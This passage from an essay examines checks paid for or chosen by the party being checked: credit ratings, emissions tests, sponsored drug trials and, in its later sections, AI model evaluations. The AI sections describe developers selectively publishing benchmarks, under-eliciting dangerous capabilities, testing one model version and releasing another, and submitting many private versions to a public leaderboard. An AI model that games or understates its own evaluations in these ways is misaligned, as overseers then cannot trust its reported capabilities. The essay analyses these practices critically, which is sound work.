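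Scam advertising is a different problem, in which real people see ads placed by fraudsters. In November 2025, Reuters described internal documents in which Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Meta banned an advertiser only if its systems estimated at least a 95% chance of fraud, and charged higher prices to suspicious advertisers below that threshold. A Meta spokesman said the revenue estimate was rough and included too much, and that the documents gave a selective view.

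The $16 billion figure is about scam ads, not fake traffic. An advertiser who buys fake traffic loses money and could in principle investigate, whereas a scam advertiser wants the platform to find nothing, and the people who see the ads are harmed.

### Why the total is so uncertain

Estimates of worldwide ad fraud vary widely. PYMNTS's *Uber Sues Fetch Media For Fraudulent Ads* gives $16.4 billion for 2017, while *Dissecting Click Fraud Autonomy in the Wild* (2021) cites Juniper Research's figure of $42 billion for 2019. CHEQ's *The Economic Cost of Bad Actors on the Internet* (2020) puts the 2020 total at $35 billion. George Mason University's article puts fraud at more than 20% of spending, which would be more than $135 billion of its $678 billion forecast for online ad spending in 2025.

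CHEQ sells fraud detection, so a large total is good for its business. Academic papers often repeat such figures. For example, Vratonjic and colleagues took their 14.1% rate of fake clicks in 2009 from Click Forensics, another maker of detection tools. An ad network would have the opposite bias. Researchers covered in eWeek's *Ad Networks a Digital Paradise for Cyber-Criminals, Researchers Find* concluded that no single party could see who gets paid what for any click, so even a disinterested estimate would involve a lot of guesswork.

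### Tolerating fraud and preferring not to know

Some of this has an innocent explanation, which is that removing fraud can cost a buyer more than it saves. Suppose 10% of a $10 million budget goes to fraud, and a cleaner supply would cut this to 2% but cost an extra $1 million. The company would spend $1 million to save $800,000, so it should leave things as they are. The network in Chen and colleagues' model makes a similar calculation when it relaxes its filter to keep honest publishers.

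Wilbur and Zhu find in *Click Fraud* that fraud need not cost advertisers anything if they know how much there is. When *x*% of clicks are fake, advertisers lower their bids by *x*%. If a real click is worth $1 and 20% of clicks are fake, an advertiser bids 80 cents, and $80 buys 100 clicks, of which 80 are real. When advertisers are unsure what share of clicks are fake, the search engine's revenue can rise or fall.

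A buyer who tolerates fraud in this sense needs an estimate of its rate to decide what to bid and when a cleaner supply would be worth the money. A buyer who prefers not to know will avoid the estimate even when it is cheap. Whether the buyer measures the fraud and adjusts the price is therefore a better way to tell the two apart than how much fraud remains.

By this standard, Uber's earlier spending is hard to call rational tolerance. Turning off a tenth of the ads for a while was a cheap test, and it led to savings of about $100 million a year. Uber may simply have been mistaken, since a growing company could sincerely fear losing riders, and the records do not show why it kept spending. The buyers Battelle described knew about the fraud and tolerated it because removing it would have hurt their own results. Their employers paid for it and may have known nothing. Meta also had an estimate,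 but a company that weighs its revenue against other people's losses can tolerate far more fraud than those people would accept.

An advertiser that does want to know whether its ads work has an advantage over most buyers, because it can switch off some ads and see whether sales fall. An investor who wants to know whether a bond is safe has no such test and may have to wait years for a default.

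## Credit ratings and emissions tests, where clients can pick a lenient examiner

Most investors rely on a credit rating agency to judge whether a bond is safe. The agency grades the chance that the borrower will repay, from AAA for the safest bonds down to D for those in default. Grades of BBB− and above count as "investment grade", and everything lower is "junk". The three big US agencies are Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, the 2011 report of a two-year inquiry by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, cites accounts that these three issue about 98% of all ratings. The bond's issuer normally pays for the rating.

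### How a pool of mortgages earned an AAA rating

Before 2008, investment banks pooled thousands of home loans and sold investors mortgage-backed securities, which were rights to the repayments. The bank divided each pool into slices, called tranches. Repayments went first to investors in the top slice, and losses fell first on the bottom one. The bank gave a rating agency data on the loans, and the agency used a model to estimate how many would default. The agency then judged how large the top slice could be and still deserve an AAA rating.

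Suppose a pool contains $100 million of loans, and the agency thinks losses will almost certainly stay below $20 million. The bank can then sell $80 million as AAA. If the agency puts that limit at $10 million instead, the bank can sell $90 million as AAA. Buyers of AAA bonds accept less interest, perhaps 5% instead of 8%, so with the lower estimate the bank saves $300,000 a year on the extra $10 million.

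Banks also combined lower slices from many pools into a new pool and divided it in the same way to make a collateralised debt obligation (CDO). Much of a CDO could earn an AAA rating even though the slices inside it had not, provided that those slices were unlikely to fail together. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis* describes the separate model that Moody's used for CDOs.

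Banks charged $1 million to $8 million to put together and sell a mortgage-backed security, and $5 million to $10 million for a CDO, according to the Senate inquiry's press release, *Senate Investigations Subcommittee Releases Levin-Coburn Report On the Financial Crisis* (2011). Rating agencies earned up to $135,000 for rating a mortgage-backed security and up to $750,000 for a CDO.

Many investors also had reason to welcome generous ratings, even though they stood to lose money if the bonds defaulted. Rules allowed many pension funds, insurers and banks to hold only investment-grade bonds, or made them set aside more capital against lower-rated ones. Suppose a bank must hold $8 of capital against every $100 of ordinary bonds, but only $1.60 against every $100 of AAA bonds. With $8 million of capital, it can own $100 million of ordinary bonds or $500 million of AAA ones. It would welcome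 an AAA-rated bond that pays a little more interest than a truly safe bond would. The employee who buys it collects a bonus this year, and the default may come long after.

Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, add that investors who already own a bond may not want to hear of a downgrade, especially if accounting rules make them report the lower price at once. Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* quotes a remark that "ratings quality has surprisingly few friends".

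Some evidence suggests that investors act on this motive. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. An agency with no issuers to please would have little reason to do this unless its subscribers wanted risky bonds to count as safe. But investors who aren't bound by such a rule have good reason to want accurate ratings, so the 2008 market came close to, but did not fully meet, the definition of a shared interest in a clean result.

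### Market share at Moody's and S&P

The Senate investigators obtained hundreds of thousands of internal documents from Moody's and S&P. In one 2004 email, S&P managers arranged to discuss changing their criteria for some CDOs "because of the ongoing threat of losing deals". Eric Kolchinsky, who helped run CDO ratings at Moody's, told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that managers had to justify every deal they "missed" if their market share fell by even a few percentage points. Another Moody's analyst, Richard Michalek, testified that his new boss had met the investment banks and learned that they found Michalek difficult because he commented too much on their documents. The boss then asked him, he said, why he should not be fired.

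In October 2007, when Moody's was downgrading CDOs every day, its CDO managers were asked in an email whether a fall in market share from over 98% to 94% was a reason for concern.

Some S&P staff knew how bad the loans were. In September 2006, one employee wrote that the head of the group monitoring existing ratings was seeing losses of nearly 50% on some loans. The employee would have loved to publish the data but thought it "maybe too much of a powder keg". The mass downgrades began ten months later. According to the Subcommittee, over 90% of the AAA ratings that mortgage-backed securities received in 2006 and 2007 eventually fell to junk, including all 75 on securities backed by one lender's 2006 loans.

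Not everyone involved sincerely believed the good news, and an agency that issues ratings it knows will not last is misleading people. But the investigators chose these emails from an enormous collection, so the emails show that the pressure existed, not how many ratings it changed. Pay was not the only cause. Frank Raiter, who ran S&P's home-mortgage ratings until 2005, begins his list of causes in *Written Statement of Frank L. Raiter* (2010) with the government's lack of oversight of the agencies.

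The agencies eventually suffered for their mistakes. Between January 2007 and January 2009, the share prices of Moody's and S&P's parent company fell by nearly 70%, though part of that was due to the general crash. Concern for reputation was supposed to make examiners careful beforehand, but the penalty came too late to do that, after several years of record revenue.

### How honest agencies can produce inflated ratings

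Ratings can be too high even if every agency is honest, because an issuer can ask several agencies for a rating and publish only the most favourable. This practice is called ratings shopping. In Skreta and Veldkamp's model, from *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, the agencies' estimates are right on average, but this selection makes the published ratings too high on average.

Suppose a security deserves a score of 70 and needs 75 for an AAA rating. Each agency is equally likely to score it 60, 70 or 80, independently of the others. The issuer publishes the best score it receives.

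| Agencies asked | Average published score | Chance of an AAA rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0 | 33% |
| 2 | 74.4 | 56% |
| 3 | 76.7 | 70% |
| 5 | 78.6 | 87% |

With three agencies, 19 of the 27 equally likely combinations of scores include at least one 80. The security therefore gets an AAA rating 70% of the time, although any one agency would award it only a third of the time. More competition makes the problem worse, because the issuer has more scores to choose from.

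The size of the problem depends on how much the agencies disagree. If the security were simple, so that each agency gave it 68, 70 or 72, the best of three scores would average 71.3 and the security would never get an AAA rating. Skreta and Veldkamp argue that this explains the timing of the ratings inflation. Issuers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s, and Skreta and Veldkamp point out that upgrades outnumbered downgrades for most of that period, so payment by issuers alone cannot explain the timing. They attribute it to the arrival of complex securities on which honest agencies could differ widely.

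An investor who knew that the issuer had asked three agencies could subtract 6.7 points from the published score. But investors usually see only the published rating and cannot tell how many others the issuer rejected. A regulation that lets banks hold less capital against AAA bonds makes no such correction.

Agencies can also respond to shopping by raising their own ratings to win business, which *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) calls catering. Unlike shopping, catering requires the agency to depart from its own judgement. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) looked for this kind of adjustment in 916 CDOs by comparing one top agency's ratings with its own main model's results. The agency often allowed a larger AAA slice than the model implied, and it tended to add more when the model implied a smaller slice.

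CDOs with big adjustments to the model's result later suffered more severe downgrades than the others. If the agencies had overruled their models for good reasons, such as factors the models left out, these CDOs should have done about as well as the rest. The adjustments look more like an effort to reach the rating the bank wanted, although the comparison cannot show what the analysts were thinking.

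### When S&P started charging issuers

Rating agencies once charged the investors who read their ratings. Moody's began charging issuers instead in 1970, and S&P followed in 1974. Both agencies rated many of the same bonds during the four years in between. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) used Moody's rating of each bond as a benchmark for S&P's. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while it still charged investors, and rose to match them after it switched to charging issuers.

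A change in the economy would probably have moved both agencies' ratings, so the benchmark rules out the most obvious alternative explanation. Jiang and colleagues also found that S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that were expected to bring in larger fees or had weaker credit, where the agency had more to gain by being generous. This is strong evidence that who pays affects the ratings, but it does not prove that the higher ratings were wrong. S&P may have been too strict when it worked for investors, who are more willing to forgive a missed opportunity than a default.

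Mählmann (2011) found in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?* that companies that had been with an agency longer had better ratings than similar companies, but did not default less often. Investors seem to have noticed, since they paid less for these companies' bonds than the ratings alone would suggest.

### Does competition make examiners more lenient?

Politicians and regulators have often hoped that more competition would improve ratings. Becker and Milbourn tested this on corporate bonds, which are ordinary loans to companies. Fitch's share of ratings in the median industry rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007. Its share grew faster in some industries than in others, so they examined how S&P's and Moody's ratings changed where Fitch became a stronger rival.

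The older agencies' ratings went up as Fitch's share grew. For a typical increase in that share (one standard deviation, or 14 percentage points), about one company in five received a rating one step higher. The estimate falls to about one in nine, and is less certain, when each company is compared only with itself over time. Ratings also became less informative. In one analysis, junk-rated companies were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade companies to default within three years where Fitch's share was low, but 2.2 times as likely where it was high.

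Becker and Milbourn do not think shopping explains this, because S&P and Moody's rate practically every public US corporate bond whether or not the issuer pays. They favor the explanation that agencies protect their reputations to earn high profits later, and competition reduces those profits.

The result is disputed. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found no relation between Fitch's market share and ratings after accounting for hidden differences between industries that could affect both. Becker and Milbourn had also tried to rule out such differences, partly by predicting Fitch's growth from its 1995 market shares alone. It is still uncertain whether competition inflated corporate bond ratings.

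Vehicle emissions tests are a clearer example. The owner wants the car to pass, the garage wants the owner to come back, and the people who breathe the exhaust are not present. Between 2007 and 2010, New York State fixed the price of a test, so garages could not compete on price. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues studied 28 million tests at 11,423 licensed stations. An owner whose car had failed was 11% less likely to return to the same station the next year, and losing that customer could cost the garage thousands of dollars in repair work.

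Each extra rival within 0.2 miles raised a station's pass rate by less than 0.1 percentage points. About 93% of cars passed anyway, so this amounts to roughly one in every hundred cars that would otherwise have failed. The effect is small, but it appears in the places where one would expect cheating:

- Stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of a city or a utility, did not respond to nearby rivals. They had no customers to lose.
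- The effect was nearly three times the average for cars built from 1996 to 2000 and almost absent for newer ones. A mechanic can hide a fault by erasing it from the car's computer, and the rules for older cars made this easier.
- New stations, which had few regular customers and a high chance of closing, responded more strongly than established ones.
- Rivals made no difference for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to shop around.

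Better cars or better mechanics in busy areas probably don't explain all of this. In a separate study, *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, Pierce and Snyder found that when a state tightened its emissions limits, over half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately.

The effect in New York may be small only because stations there already had so many rivals that one more hardly mattered. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) studies Chile, where the government decides how many firms may test cars in each town. After the government brought an extra firm into 13 local markets, the smog-test pass rate at existing stations rose from 90% to about 95%, which roughly halved the share of cars they rejected. The effect was strongest where a station had previously had no local competitor. When Barahona and colleagues applied the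 New York method to Santiago, which has many competing stations, they also found almost no effect.

Chilean stations may not repair cars, sell parts or advertise, so they were competing for little more than the test fee. Officials visited them every week without warning and could cancel their concessions, but pass rates still rose. Air pollution near the affected stations increased by about 20%, which makes it unlikely that the stations had merely stopped failing clean cars. The main weakness is that only 13 markets changed, and the estimates become smaller and less precise without an adjustment for each station's long-term trend.

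Pass rates for brakes, lights and other safety checks rose by a similar amount, but accidents did not. Barahona and colleagues suggest that drivers learn about a dangerous fault even when the station passes the car, and then repair it or drive more carefully. Drivers have much less reason to act on exhaust fumes, which mostly harm other people.

Car owners want a certificate, so competition rewards the station most likely to give them one. Competition had the opposite effect in Mungamuru and Weis's model of ad fraud, because advertisers wanted real customers.

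### Why ordinary corporate bonds held up better

Payment by the client does not ruin every check. Issuers had paid for both corporate bond ratings and mortgage ratings since the 1970s, but the corporate ratings did not fail along with the mortgage ratings. In 1995, a journalist whom the Senate report quotes wrote that a company's treasurer would probably rank rating agencies "somewhere between a trip to the dentist and an IRS audit". Becker and Milbourn cite several studies that looked for ratings shopping in corporate bonds and did not find it, and one covering 1997 to 2002 in which concern for reputation outweighed the conflict of interest.

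The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) goes further and defends the issuer-pays model as a whole. It argues that issuer-pays ratings give a stronger and less biased signal than ratings paid for by investors or sponsored by governments. It also finds that, even among mortgage securities and CDOs, those with higher ratings defaulted less often over ten years. This is a fair point about the order of the ratings, but investors and regulators also relied on how safe each rating implied a security was. A fund that may hold only AAA bonds needs them to be very safe, not just safer than BBB bonds.

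The two markets differ in the size of their clients. In 2008, S&P charged companies up to 0.0425% of the value of most bonds they issued, or $212,500 on a $500 million bond. An agency with thousands of such clients loses little if one of them leaves. But a bank that brought an agency 40 CDOs a year, at the top fee of $750,000 each, would generate $30 million in annual fees. In the effort model from earlier, *F*, the loss from reporting a flaw, is far larger for that bank. In an S&P email from August 2006, among the exhibits of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, the writer complained that colleagues had become so beholden to their top issuers that they had "a kind of Stockholm syndrome". AI evaluators have even fewer potential clients among the developers of the strongest models.

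Another difference is whether outsiders can check the product. Public companies publish accounts, so agencies can rate their bonds without their help and investors can judge the bonds independently. The issuer of a mortgage-backed security could prevent an unwanted rating by withholding the data on the loans. Even an investor who had the data would have struggled to analyse something as complex as a CDO built from slices of other securities.

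Slow feedback matters too, but it cannot explain the whole difference. Agencies first rate many corporate bonds 10 or even 20 years before repayment is due, so those ratings also take a long time to prove right or wrong. But agencies had a long history of corporate defaults to learn from. They had no comparable history for the new kinds of mortgage, and a long run of rising house prices had hidden the weaknesses of those loans.

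An emissions testing station has hundreds of small customers, and a test takes minutes. But nearly all of the customers want to pass, and each can easily go to another station. The company-pays model seems to work best when no single client matters much, the product is simple enough for honest examiners to agree, and somebody who wants the truth can check the result. The last condition is probably the most important, since emissions tests meet the first two and still go wrong.

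### Changing who chooses and who pays

After the crisis, US reformers proposed to stop banks from choosing their own agencies. In May 2010, the Senate voted for a board that would assign an agency to rate each new mortgage-backed security or similar product. The issuer would still have paid, but an agency could no longer have won business by giving generous ratings. Congress weakened the proposal in the final Dodd-Frank Act, its main response to the crisis, and told the Securities and Exchange Commission to study the idea first. The Commission published its study in December 2012 and held a public discussion in 2013, but it never adopted the plan, so issuers still choose their agencies.

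The plan was therefore never tried on credit ratings, though researchers have tested central assignment in an experiment with pollution auditors. Under the plan, an agency with a guaranteed share of the work would have had less reason to do it well. The Senate investigators recommended in 2011 that the Commission rank agencies by the accuracy of their ratings. A board could have used such a ranking to give better agencies more work, but it might have waited years for enough defaults to tell good agencies from lucky ones.

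Making investors pay again would remove the issuer's influence more directly, but investors can share a rating without paying for it. If a rating costs $100,000 to produce and 100 investors each pay $2,000 for it, the agency takes in $200,000. If 60 of them get a copy from a friend instead, it takes in only $80,000, too little to keep producing ratings. Becker and Milbourn cite the observation that agencies switched to charging issuers at about the time cheap photocopying spread. Copying is now far easier. Skreta and Veldkamp conclude that ratings ordered by investors would be less biased, but that the market for them could collapse.

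An investor-pays agency would also have to please its clients, and Fazeli's evidence on Egan-Jones suggests that some investors prefer generous ratings. Changing who pays helps only if the new payer wants accurate findings. In drug research, the company that hopes to sell a medicine often pays for the trial and helps decide what it measures.

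## Clinical trials, where results lean towards the sponsor without being false

A drug trial has more safeguards than most of the checks described so far. Researchers assign patients to treatments at random so that the groups start out alike. In a double-blind trial, neither the patients nor their doctors know which treatment each patient is getting. But the company that makes one of the treatments often pays for the trial. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) cites estimates that industry funds 70% of trials and that a late-stage trial costs $35 million on average. Company-funded trials tend to favour the company's product, which can happen without anyone inventing a patient or altering a number.

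### One drug, four trials

If a new antidepressant and an older rival each help 50 patients in 100 at their best doses, fair trials would on average show no difference between them.

The company first chooses the rival drug's dose. At a low dose that some doctors prescribe, the rival helps only 44 patients in 100, which gives the new drug a lead of 6 percentage points. The company plans four trials with 200 patients in each group. The leads would vary by chance, coming out at 10, 9, 4 and 1 points, or 6 on average.

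Halfway through the first trial, the new drug is 14 points ahead. This is just enough to be statistically significant, meaning that a gap this large would appear less than 5% of the time if the drugs were equally good. The company stops the trial, arguing that it would be wrong to keep giving patients the worse drug. The second half would have reduced the lead to 10 points. Repeated checking also makes it more likely that the new drug will appear better by chance. If two drugs are equally good, a single check at the end will significantly favour the new one 2.5% of the time, but with five checks along the way this rises to about 7%.

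The second trial ends with a 9-point lead, which is not significant. But the researchers measured ten outcomes, and patients on the new drug slept significantly better, so the published article opens with sleep. If the drugs did not really differ and the ten outcomes were unrelated, there would be a 22% chance that at least one outcome significantly favoured the new drug. The company publishes these two trials but not the other two.

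| What the company has done so far | Average lead of the new drug |
|---|---|
| Tested both drugs at their best doses | 0 points |
| Given the rival at a low dose | 6 points |
| Stopped the first trial halfway | 7 points |
| Published only the two best trials | 11.5 points |

Both articles conclude that the new drug is better than the standard treatment. Every figure in them is correct, but a doctor who reads them will expect the new drug to help about one extra patient in nine.

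### How often results favour the sponsor

The broadest evidence comes from *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a Cochrane review that combined 75 papers comparing company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Company-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 in every 100 other studies favoured a product, about 64 in every 100 company-funded studies would report favourable results and 67 would reach favourable conclusions. Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions. Only four papers compared findings about side effects,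 too few to show whether those findings differed.

More recent trials show a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that 92% of trials funded only by industry favoured the sponsor's treatment, compared with 80% of those with mixed funding. Heavily cited trials are not typical, since doctors may be more likely to cite successful trials.

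One innocent explanation is that companies back better drugs. A company that has seen the early results would be foolish to spend $35 million on a drug it expected to fail. The Cochrane review can't rule this out, because the company-funded and independent studies often tested different products. Oostrom found that this is partly true. Companies do fund trials of more effective drugs, though they also test them against weaker competitors. Finding out whether the sponsor also matters requires comparing trials of the same drugs.

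### The same drugs under different sponsors

Heres and colleagues (2006), in *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, examined trials that compared newer schizophrenia drugs with each other. They took 30 abstracts of company-funded trials, replaced the drugs' names with "Drug A" and "Drug B", and removed the doses. Two doctors who did not know who had funded the trials then judged which drug each abstract favoured, and in 27 of the 30 it was the sponsor's.

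Trials comparing the same two drugs reached opposite conclusions, with the trials each manufacturer paid for favoring its own drug. The two drugs cannot each be better than the other overall, but each company's results could still be correct for the doses and patients it tested.

Heres and colleagues found many choices that could have helped the sponsor. Research from the mid-1990s had found that risperidone worked best at 4 to 8 mg a day, and that higher doses brought more side effects but no extra benefit. Risperidone's manufacturer used 2 to 6 mg in some trials, while several competitors' trials allowed up to 12 mg. Some trials limited olanzapine to 15 mg, although 20 mg was the most effective dose. Researchers rarely reported whether they had excluded patients whom the older drug had already failed to help. Including those patients would put the older drug at a disadvantage.

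Other trials were designed to show only that a drug was not much worse than its rival. In two of them, a little over 60% of the rival's effect was good enough. By that standard, if the rival lowered a symptom score by 20 points, a drug that lowered it by about 12 could count as equivalent.

Heres and colleagues considered most of these problems subtle and saw no attempt to mislead. They also had no proof that the choices had changed the results. Proving that would require repeating a trial without the suspect feature.

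Oostrom applied the same idea to 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. In one of her examples, Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor was more effective than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of the three with other funding. Across all the trials, a drug's measured advantage over the placebo or the weakest drug in the trial was 49% larger when its own manufacturer was involved. She compared only trials of the same pair of treatments, so neither the quality of the sponsor's drug nor the choice of a weaker competitor can explain the difference.

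Companies often run their trials earlier in a drug's life, when a lucky result may have helped it win approval, but adjusting for this reduced the effect only slightly. The effect was also larger when comparing trials sponsored by rival companies than when comparing company-funded trials with independent ones, which makes sense if each company's involvement favours its own drug. Most of the trials were of antidepressants, and there were too few antipsychotic trials to show a clear effect on their own.

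### Trials that doctors never saw

*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared two accounts of the same trials. To get a drug approved in the United States, a company must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of every trial it runs for that purpose, including the failures. Turner and colleagues took the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, and looked for the matching journal articles.

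The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published. It considered the other 36 negative or questionable. Of these, 22 were never published, 11 were published in articles that in Turner and colleagues' opinion conveyed a positive result, and 3 were published as negative or questionable. A doctor who read every article would therefore have seen 48 positive trials out of 51, or 94%, while the FDA considered 38 out of 74, or 51%, positive. The drugs' average effect was 32% larger in the journals than in the FDA's files. Better drugs cannot explain this gap, because both accounts describe the same drugs and the same patients.

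Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in an update with the same title, describe how an article presented two failed trials of the antidepressant desvenlafaxine as a success. The article combined the trials and changed the method of allowing for patients who had dropped out. The combined result was significant, but would not have been without the change of method. It appeared in the abstract, while the separate trials' failures appeared on the fifth page of the results.

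*The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases* followed 105 antidepressant trials, including Turner's original 74, through each of these stages. The FDA judged about half of them positive. Only 25 of the 52 negative trials were published. Ten of those were reported as positive because the articles dropped or reordered outcomes, and five more had abstracts that presented the treatment as effective. To someone who read only the abstracts, 67 of the 77 published trials (87%) would have appeared positive.

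All of this is selective reporting: publishing favourable tests or measures and leaving out the others. It resembles ratings shopping, except that the company is choosing among its own trials. Oostrom estimates that unpublished trials account for between half and 90% of the sponsor's advantage, depending on how many exist. The features of trial design that she could observe, such as dose and length, explained about 4% of it, though with a very wide margin of error. For antidepressants, at least, unpublished trials seem to matter more than unfair doses. Since 2005, many journals have required companies to register trials in advance, and the problem appears to have shrunk.

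The sponsors may not be solely responsible, since researchers and editors also gain from positive results. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the negative trials or journals had rejected them. Negative results also go unpublished when no drug company is paying. *From case-control averages to validated subgroups* cites 238 trials funded by the Stanley Medical Research Institute, a non-profit organisation, where 86% of the positive trials were published but only 53% of the negative ones.

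Selective reporting also affects some drugs more than others. *Publication Bias in Antipsychotic Trials* used the FDA's files in the same way and found that the average effect of antipsychotics was only slightly larger in the journals than in the files, a difference that could be due to chance.

In one area, animal experiments on drugs for heart disease, *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found larger effects in the independent studies. One possible reason is that overly optimistic animal results can lead a company to lose a lot of money on human trials, while an academic who publishes such results has less to lose. The company-funded studies were still more likely to conclude in favour of the drug (18 of 19, against 21 of 28 of the others).

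### Why checks of study quality did not remove the gap

Lundh and colleagues found no difference between company-funded and other studies in how well they randomised patients, concealed their assignments or kept track of them. Company-funded studies did better on blinding. A reader therefore can't remove the lean towards the sponsor just by discarding careless trials.

These checks assess whether a study measured something properly, but a trial can accurately measure the difference between a good dose of one drug and a poor dose of another. Reviewers who examine one trial at a time also can't tell that two others are missing. Both published trials of the invented drug would pass most standard checks, although a careful reviewer might object to the early stopping and the switch to sleep.

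The checks also don't cover the researchers' conclusions. In the Cochrane review, results and conclusions agreed 0.83 times as often in company-funded studies as in other studies. A doctor with little time may remember only the conclusion.

### The same choices in AI testing

A developer can make nearly all of these choices when it tests a model. *GardenBench* (2026) warns that developers can publish the benchmarks on which a model does well and leave out the rest. According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), whoever promotes a model usually also chooses and tests the rivals. Testing a rival model with poorly written instructions is similar to testing a rival drug at the wrong dose.

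A model's score also depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out its abilities. They can improve the instructions, give the model better tools or allow it more computing time. A developer has a reason to try hard when it wants to show off a model's skill, and a reason not to when a low score would show that the model is safe. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) reviewed developers' reports on tests of dangerous chemistry and biology abilities and found that many gave only basic information about elicitation. Readers may need more detail to judge whether a score is close to the most the model can do.

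A company can also test one version of a model and release another. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, told an interviewer that the results for its Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit", according to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026). He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

The number of attempts also matters. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which visitors ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Some companies tested many private versions there before a release, and only the version they released had to appear in the ranking. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta before the release of Llama 4.

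They entered two identical copies of one model to see how much a second attempt could help. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the scores of the identical copies were within the normal margin of error. That is true, but choosing the best of several scores is a problem because scores vary by luck. If a company entered 27 identical copies and each score had a typical random error of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average.

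LMArena, which runs the ranking, has a better argument that the advantage shrinks over time, because voting continues after a release and new votes gradually reduce the effect of luck. It estimates the advantage at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It also criticises Singh and colleagues for choosing the spread of the scores themselves in a simulation that found much larger gains. Their paper reports the result inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. The real experiment is therefore better evidence than the simulation.

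Even with fresh votes, a company with 27 versions may find one that really is better at pleasing the ranking's visitors but not at much else. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, complains that LMArena's initial reply did not address the unpublished scores, which would have helped outsiders judge how well the companies were doing. LMArena later promised to label some scores "provisional" until enough new votes had come in. LMArena has a stake in the dispute, but so do several of Singh's co-authors, who disclosed that they worked for Cohere, whose models compete in the ranking.

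It is hard to tell how much selective reporting distorts AI results overall. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measured models' abilities on nine benchmarks it classed as targets for developers, compared the results with those from ten other benchmarks, and found no statistically significant sign of gaming. With only 19 benchmarks, the comparison could have missed a modest effect.

Readers also get little of the information they would need to correct for bias themselves. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) scored how fully 20 AI evaluation reports disclosed various facts, on a scale from 0 to 2. The average was 0.35 for the testers' access and resources, and 0.15 for how the testers were chosen and paid.

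### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

AI is easier to check than drugs in one respect, since an outsider with a modest budget can rerun many benchmarks on a released model, while few people can afford to repeat a drug trial. *GardenBench* mentions that outside researchers have sometimes reported lower scores than the developers had. But rerunning benchmarks works best for ordinary skills, because a test for dangerous knowledge may need a version of the model without safeguards, which only the developer can supply.

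A more worrying difference is that a drug company has a good reason to run its trial well. It usually wants the trial to detect a benefit, and sloppy measurement tends to hide one, which may be why industry trials do well on blinding. A developer that tests for a dangerous ability would prefer to find nothing, and a sloppy test makes that more likely. The closest equivalent in medicine is a search for side effects, on which the Cochrane review had very little evidence.

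AI also has no equivalent of the FDA's files. Turner and colleagues could compare 94% with 51% because companies had to give the FDA their failed trials as well as their successful ones. Nobody outside a developer has a complete list of the tests it ran on a model, so outsiders can't make the same comparison for system cards. Only a public authority can demand such a list, and some authorities also have reasons to prefer that tests find no problems.

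## Public authorities that share the interest in a clean result

Officials at a public authority can have their own reasons to hope that a check finds nothing, even if nobody offers them money. The authority seems the party most likely to want the truth because it has nothing to sell and voters expect it to protect them.

### Why an official may hope to find nothing

Industrial policy is one reason public authorities share the interest in a clean result. Governments want local companies to grow, export and hire. *Artificially Inevitable* (2026), a paper from the New York City Public Advocate that argues for guardrails on AI, credits the tech sector with much of the city's growth since the pandemic. An official who finds a serious flaw in a local company's product may undermine other officials' efforts to help such companies grow.

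Officials may also depend on the company, because its engineers often understand the product better than anyone in government and it may be free to refuse access. In August 2026, the White House invited AI companies to review its new safety framework, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026). Consulting people who know the technology makes sense, but the companies were commenting on a framework meant for them.

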